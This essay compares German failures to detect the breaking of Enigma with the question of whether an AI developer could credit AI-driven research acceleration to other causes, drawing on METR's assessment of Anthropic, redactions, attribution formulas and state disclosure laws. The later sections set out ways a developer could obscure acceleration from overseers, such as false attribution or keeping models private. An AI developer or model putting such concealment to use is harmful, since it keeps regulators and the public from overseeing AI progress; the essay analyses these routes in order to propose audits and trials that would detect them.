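In later models, the hidden state changes during play. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) contrasts this case with Aumann and Maschler's fixed state, and finds that the informed player should reveal information at some levels of the other player's belief and withhold it at others. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) also treats such games. These games are a little closer to the war, in which Bletchley lost ciphers and recovered them. But their state changes by chance, with fixed probabilities, whereas German suspicion could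 cause a change of cipher, which the rule on cover existed to prevent.

### What the Axis blamed

In the Mediterranean, Axis officers blamed Italian traitors and the reconnaissance aircraft that the British had meant them to see. In the Atlantic, the German navy mostly blamed technology. Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, studied several of the navy's surviving investigations and found that they attributed leaks to agents and, above all, to the Allies' supposed superiority in radar and other location methods. On the American side, USCIB also reports that the Germans decided the Allies had new devices that could find targets unerringly from a great distance.

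*German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, OP-20-G, describes how the German navy acted on this belief. In August 1943 it set up a radar section and put special effort into receivers that could detect Allied radar. U-boats had to report any location device they met, and headquarters sent the lessons to boats at sea in numbered "Experience Messages". Early in 1944 some boats carried extra equipment and trained men to search for frequencies that the standard receiver might be missing. The Germans also feared that the Allies had receivers sensitive enough to locate a submarine, until a prisoner from a Wellington bomber helped to dispel that fear in December 1943.

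The Germans had good reason to blame radar for their losses, and would often have been right. Allied radar was very good, and by the spring of 1943 convoy escorts and long-range aircraft carried a new ten-centimetre type that helped defeat the U-boats.

The Germans could correctly blame carrier aircraft for the loss of refuelling U-boats without fully explaining how the aircraft had found them. American carrier aircraft sank *U-118* in June 1943 within six miles of a refuelling position that the Germans had announced by radio twelve days earlier. In July they sank *U-487* when it had almost reached its assigned position. On 16 August U-boat headquarters told its boats that one or more carriers were protecting the convoys between America and Gibraltar. It cited "the unexplained loss of several submarines homeward bound" as evidence, and warned them to expect carrier aircraft anywhere between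 Gibraltar, New York and 25 degrees north.

The carriers were certainly there, but unexplained losses were weak evidence for them, because a broken cipher would have produced such losses too. Headquarters could have compared how often carrier aircraft found U-boats at announced meeting places with how often they found them elsewhere. If the carriers were merely searching, the difference should have been small.

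The Germans had some excuse for missing the pattern, because a chance encounter could have explained the loss of *U-487*. On the day it sank, the American routing plot showed a convoy bound from Gibraltar to America within nine miles of the refuelling position, and the carrier was escorting that convoy. The German navy had helped to cause this by placing a line of U-boats farther north, which pushed the convoy's route southwards.

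### The German inquiries

The Germans investigated the security of their ciphers more than once. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly top-secret American study named after the Polish project to read Enigma, covers the main events. In 1939 the Germans captured Polish papers that included decrypts of their own messages. They changed the procedure for sending message settings and used more cables on the machine's plugboard, then let the matter drop. In early August 1943 the German navy found that Allied forces had visited all its recent meeting places at sea. That month an agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. The naval high command eventually accepted that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat ciphers for a short time in 1943, but decided they could have done so only by capturing the settings or buying them from a traitor. According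 to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book *Delusions of Intelligence*, Germany's wartime code makers accepted only in 1974 that the Allies had broken Enigma.

### Faith in the machine

Ratcliff and Meyer disagree about how much the Germans suspected. Ratcliff writes that the internal investigations all certified the ciphers as secure. Meyer thinks German officers spoke more confidently after the war than they had acted during it. In late 1942, for instance, General Martini, the air force's chief signal officer, called Enigma only "50 percent secure" and banned operational orders by radio. Meyer believes that by 1944 the Germans were behaving as if the Allies were reading their messages.

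Both can be right, because the Germans could distrust the people who handled the settings and still trust the machine. They split their traffic among more keys so that one traitor could betray less of it. They also gave U-boats a code word that altered the printed settings and was known only to an officer aboard. These sensible precautions against theft made Bletchley's work harder, but they left the basic machine in service.

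The code word should also have helped the investigators test whether a traitor was selling printed settings, because if one was, U-boats that used a new code word should have become safer. When the Allies kept appearing at U-boat meeting places, the high command could have treated this as evidence against treachery. Instead it supposed that the Allies must have obtained the code word as well.

German confidence in Enigma rested largely on the number of its settings. Jürgen Rohwer, in Beesly and colleagues, put the total for the three-wheel naval machine at about 160 trillion. This is far too low, since ten plugboard cables alone can be connected in about 150 trillion ways. Even on Rohwer's figure, a clerk who tried one setting every second would need five million years to try them all. The Germans concluded that anyone who found the right setting would do so too late to use it.

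The arithmetic is correct, but it measures the difficulty of trying every setting, which Bletchley did not do. Its staff guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, and used the Bombe to reject huge numbers of settings that could not have produced it. Ratcliff (2003), in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, blames the Germans' misplaced confidence on neglect of what the subtitle calls "the practical mathematics of cipher machines".

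In 1944 the German navy assigned a young lieutenant named Frowein to study Enigma's security. Within a few months he found a similar weakness, showing that about 50 letters of known text were enough to recover a key. The navy decorated him and ordered new wheels, but too late to matter. His success suggests that Germany had the talent to discover the problem several years earlier, if anyone senior had wanted to look for it.

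A prisoner in North Africa also told investigators that the British and Americans had a large joint "park" of punched-card machines for codebreaking. He may have been garbling the name of Bletchley Park. Nobody followed up the interrogation, although German specialists had concluded that an attack on Enigma would need such machines.

### Clues in separate offices

No single German office had all the evidence. The navy apparently never learned of the Polish decrypts, which the army held. The armed forces high command did not hear of the agent in Washington, whose report had gone to the navy. Meyer attributes this to a 1940 order by Hitler that restricted secret information and, he says, kept it from those who needed it.

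An invented example shows how splitting the evidence between offices could hide the pattern. Suppose three offices each start out 5 per cent sure that the Allies are reading their signals, and each finds one independent clue that is four times as likely if they are as if they are not. Each office would then be 17 per cent sure, and could reasonably turn to other work. An officer who started at the same 5 per cent but saw all three clues would multiply the ratios to get 64 to 1, and would be 77 per cent sure.

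Germany had separate codebreaking bureaus for the army, navy, air force and high command, and some of their chiefs disliked each other. Kempe, of the army's bureau, kept the captured Polish papers and told his rival Fenner, at the high command, only that they clearly showed someone had read Enigma. Fenner never saw the papers, and after the war he was still reluctant to believe that Enigma had been read. The Allies also split up their secrets, but at Bletchley one organisation read the traffic of all the German services.

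### German success against Allied codes

The German navy was also reading Allied signals, and it had a rule for hiding this. The introduction to its weekly intelligence bulletin, which the Allies captured in September 1944, allowed urgent information from decrypts to be sent by radio only in exceptional cases, in paraphrase and without mentioning the source. It warned that an enemy who found out would change his ciphers and destroy the work of months or even years. German officers therefore understood how using a decrypt could reveal that a cipher had been broken, but they apparently found it harder to imagine that the British were taking the same precautions.

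The Germans' own codebreaking success probably made them more confident. Until June 1943 they could read many orders to convoys and some of the Allies' daily estimates of U-boat positions. The regulations kept Ultra out of ordinary ciphers, so a German reading those estimates would have found the positions but not their source. The Germans had also captured several British Typex cipher machines at Dunkirk, without their wheels, and never managed to read Typex messages. This experience led them to believe that a good cipher machine was safe, and after the war they argued that they could not have been expected to solve Typex because Enigma was unbreakable too.

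The Germans got one of their best clues from reading convoy orders. Knowles, who tracked U-boats for the US Navy, recalled that they became suspicious when they saw convoys rerouted just as a new line of U-boats formed. This was better evidence than a count of sinkings, because a convoy could be rerouted without any aircraft having been near the U-boats. Knowles said the Germans later began changing their Enigma keys every few hours instead of once a day.

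The Allies were also slow to infer from enemy actions that the Germans were reading their convoy cipher. They did not close the leak until June 1943, after months of heavy losses. Careless German signals helped them find it, including a decrypted message to U-boats that referred to the results of German radio intelligence, a lapse Rohwer called "unpardonable". OP-20-G's analysts also looked for orders that only a German decrypt could explain. In December 1943, a group of U-boats formed up against "a slow westbound convoy" on a northern route. Slow and fast convoys usually took similar routes, but the group's orders showed that German headquarters knew the slow convoy had separated from the fast one.

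OP-20-G admitted that its analysts might never have proved the leak if the Germans had followed their own rule more carefully. Those analysts could read the U-boats' orders, while German investigators had to work mainly from what the Allies did. It would be unfair to blame the Germans for missing a pattern that the Allies, with much better evidence, also took a long time to recognise in their own losses.

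### Did the rules keep the secret?

In its postwar review, USCIB concluded that the rules in force late in the war were sound, practical for staffs to carry out, and adequate to protect the source. It made a stronger claim about the US Navy in the Atlantic, that "no word or suspicion of the real truth" had ever reached the enemy.

The claim about the Atlantic is wrong, because the agent's report of August 1943 gave nearly the whole truth and the German navy had it within the month. The review relied mainly on Allied records and conversations with Allied officers, which were good sources on how staffs had applied the rules but poor ones on what the Germans had suspected. It was also an official judgement on official practice, written for a board that had to decide how to protect the same kind of intelligence in future.

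The Allies went on reading Enigma until the end of the war, but Meyer argues that this does not prove their security rules were the reason. Meyer also doubts the assumption behind the rules, that an enemy who learns its messages are being read will put a stop to it. The Germans had proof in 1939 that the Poles had read Enigma, but they kept using the machine for the rest of the war.

The best way to judge the rules would be to compare German reactions to attacks with and without cover. Meyer provides part of this comparison. The naval alarms of 1943 and 1944 followed what Meyer calls "uncovered" attacks on meeting places at sea, much as the 1941 inquiry had followed the encounter in Tarrafal Bay. By contrast, Meyer thought that aircraft sightings had covered the attacks on Rommel's supplies and on other U-boats fairly well. The comparison is imperfect because a mid-ocean meeting place was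 also much harder to find by chance than a convoy off Sicily.

One of these alarms did lasting damage to Allied codebreaking. In March 1944 the Allies sank the tanker *Brake* and the submarine *UIT-22* at a meeting place in the Indian Ocean. The Germans still did not know how the Allies were reading Enigma, but they responded by introducing special cipher settings for individual U-boats as a precaution against traitors. Beesly, who was tracking U-boats at the Admiralty, recalled that Bletchley could not break the "one Ship Ciphers" of this period, or at least not quickly enough to be useful.

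Cover therefore seems to have mattered most before an inquiry began, because it left the Germans with fewer suspicious losses to investigate. Once they were investigating, the secret depended much more on their trust in the cipher machine and on the clues never reaching the same person. The cover rules caused neither of these, and the Allies could not have counted on either in 1941.

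## Could an AI developer credit AI-driven gains to other causes?

Suppose an AI company's models begin to do much of the work of designing their successors, and progress speeds up. The company might not want rivals to learn which research tasks its models can do, or governments to learn how fast it is moving. It could credit the progress to more computing power, newly hired researchers, better training data or one employee's good idea.

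Any of these explanations could be partly true. Like the Ninth Air Force's borrowed confidence, the story would then rest on real evidence that was too weak to justify it. There is no public evidence that an AI developer has credited AI-driven gains to other causes. Most of the relevant evidence concerns Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It has withheld evidence and, in one report, understated its acceleration, but it has also said openly that AI is speeding up its research.

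A company would be most tempted to name a false cause if the true one had consequences under its own rules. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for its threshold of dramatic acceleration. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. A company that doubled its pace but could credit the increase to new chips would therefore not have met the threshold.

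### Why honest insiders can disagree

The possible causes of a gain tend to grow together. A model that writes code quickly lets researchers test more ideas, which takes more chips. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that better models also bring in revenue, which means more money for compute.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that Anthropic and OpenAI were increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. So a company whose AI tools improved probably had more chips as well.

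Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula, borrowed from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, to divide the credit:

> software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI lets researchers do four times as much work, and the company quadruples the compute for their experiments to keep up. The extra labour multiplies progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.1, and the extra compute by 4^0.45, or about 1.9. Together they make progress four times as fast. That is two doublings, 1.1 from labour and 0.9 from compute, so AI seems to deserve 55 per cent of the credit.

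But if the company bought the chips only because its researchers had more ideas to test, AI caused the whole increase. Since an honest manager could give either answer, a dishonest one could pick the more convenient one.

Better data is also a plausible explanation. Epoch AI has suggested that most software progress might come from improvements in data quality, and warned that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of that progress by close to a factor of ten. A company could truthfully credit better data without disclosing that its models had written or filtered it.

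A developer that surveys its researchers about their productivity must still estimate how much overall progress depends on their output, which leaves room for choice. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The system card published with the model concluded that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what the company had observed. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, guessed in a July note that about 3.5-fold would be enough.

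If the poll was right, the company was far below a doubling by its own estimate and slightly past one by METR's. Switching from one estimate to the other would move the company across the threshold without anyone falsifying an answer.

The poll may also be wrong. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of judging such things accurately.

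### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study's methods. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

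METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
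| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including confidential evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. It was also not unanimous, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later increase look larger than it was.

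METR was less certain about the cause. It was confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the change, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about what did explain it. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace had doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate.

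Tadepalli objects that METR ruled out only training compute, which builds the finished model, and not the compute researchers use for experiments. The formula splits METR's 80 per cent into 44 for AI and 36 for research compute. This assumes that the price of compute stays the same however much the company buys. Tadepalli acknowledges that AI would deserve more of the credit if the price rose steeply. The objection helps in deciding whether regulators should limit research compute, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that AI drove the acceleration, because in Tadepalli's account the company added the compute in response to AI's help.

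Outsiders cannot settle the argument because much of the evidence is not public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR wrote that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, notes that it also included METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

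Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on it. Similar records could help find the cause of the acceleration, though that was not the purpose of the check.

### Redaction, understatement and false explanation

Redaction is closer to wartime silence than to a cover story. Readers of METR's assessment had to trust METR's judgement more than they would like, but nobody gave them a false explanation, and they knew that evidence was missing, who had removed it and roughly what it concerned.

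Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated AI's effect on the company's research. It said publicly that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. In that version, the company thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

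METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not a lie, but it hid how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. It also named AI as the cause, which a cover story would have avoided.

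In early November Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. Since the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, the company could accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its current models had already doubled its pace. Cotra read METR's assessment to mean that the company had already crossed the threshold.

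An earlier statement by Anthropic looks more like a cover story. In April 2026, Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher on Anthropic's index than the company's previous model had two months before. On the previous trend, that gain would have taken about six months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article on this gain, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The company said its evidence for this was what it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal its research.

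Nothing public contradicts Anthropic's statement, and it is believable because the researchers had been working with older, less capable models. But a company hiding AI's contribution could have published the same statement. Anthropic said it had interviewed the people responsible, and it gave outside reviewers more detail. The article suggests an unusually large amount of training compute may also have helped.

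The next model, Opus 4.7, fell back to the old trend. This fits a single human discovery or one unusually large model better than a lasting acceleration. But it is weak evidence, because Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 only nine days after Mythos Preview, too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much with its development.

### Where the comparison with Ultra fails

Unlike the Allies, who gained nothing by telling Germany that they could read Enigma, an AI company can gain a great deal by telling customers and investors that its models do valuable research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in the code its engineers produced each day, although it warned that this almost certainly overstated their productivity. Outsiders therefore have to watch for companies that give AI too much credit as well as too little.

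Rival laboratories are also already more suspicious than the Germans were. Everyone in the industry knows that developers use AI for research, so evidence too weak to convince a German officer that Enigma was broken might convince a rival laboratory that AI was behind a sudden gain.

Securities law makes a false explanation riskier for a company that sells shares to the public. In the United States, investors can sue over a false statement about something important to the value of their shares, and regulators can bring their own case. Silence is less risky, because the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that omitting a fact does not by itself breach Rule 10b-5(b), a central anti-fraud rule, although a half-truth can. Other rules do require companies to disclose particular facts. A company that falsely credited new chips with gains that came from AI might still be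 hard to sue, because its lawyers could point to employees who honestly believed the explanation.

An AI developer's employees could expose its cover story. The people who knew about Ultra took a special oath in wartime, and most kept the secret for about thirty years. AI researchers can leave for a rival or speak to a reporter, and many would know which work the models had done. Confidentiality agreements and shares in the company give them reasons to keep quiet, but the developer would still risk exposure each time one of them left.

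Rivals and independent testers can also measure a company's public models, so the company would struggle to hide rapid improvement in them. These tests show how fast the models are improving but not why, and they miss models that the company keeps private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The scores of its unreleased models made that view untenable. A developer that wanted to hide an acceleration might therefore do better to keep its best models private than to invent a cause for the gains.

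### How to separate the causes

Auditors could start by comparing the dates when most employees first got access to each internal model with compute records and staff-time data. Compute records could show when the company gave its researchers more chips and what they used them for. Staff-time data could show when new researchers arrived, and whether people spent less time programming and more time waiting for experiments to finish. If progress repeatedly sped up after employees got new models, and not after chip deliveries or waves of hiring, AI would be the more likely cause.

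Records alone may not be enough, since a company might release a new internal model and switch on a new data centre in the same month. A trial could separate their effects. Suppose a company randomly assigns similar research projects to four groups and scores each group's average progress after three months.

| | Usual compute | Double compute |
|---|---|---|
| Older AI tools | 10 | 12 |
| Newest AI tools | 14 | 20 |

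The newest tools alone add 4 points, and extra compute alone adds 2. Together they add 10, so 4 of those points appear only when researchers have both. No formula can settle which of the two should get credit for those 4 points. But a company that published the scores for all four combinations of tools and compute could no longer credit the whole gain to compute, because its table would show that extra compute added only 2 points with older tools.

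Companies would be reluctant to run such a trial because it means slowing some of their projects. Researchers with older tools might also pick up ideas from colleagues with newer ones, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it is. And results from small projects may not hold when a company trains its largest model.

Someone outside the company would have to check the records and the trial. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents and how they allocate compute. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for outsiders to survey and interview employees,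 managers or leaders, and for the results to be public.

Even evaluators with access are an inadequate check if the company decides what they may publish. Anthropic controlled the evidence, although METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. An auditor with a legal right to see the records would depend less on the company's goodwill.

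### What the state laws require

In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, said that public information on the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Three state laws now require some disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the main duties under all three, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the Illinois audits.

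| Law | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

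None of these duties requires a developer to state how much of its progress came from AI. SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets from the documents it must publish, if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that knowingly credited AI's work to new chips to play down such a risk could break that rule. Proving that it knew would probably take internal records or a whistleblower.

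The Illinois audits may help when a company's own framework includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, as Anthropic's does. An auditor checking whether the company followed its framework would have good reason to ask for the evidence on what caused the acceleration. The audits do not begin until 2028. Mowshowitz supports a faster route, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic and read METR's unredacted assessment.
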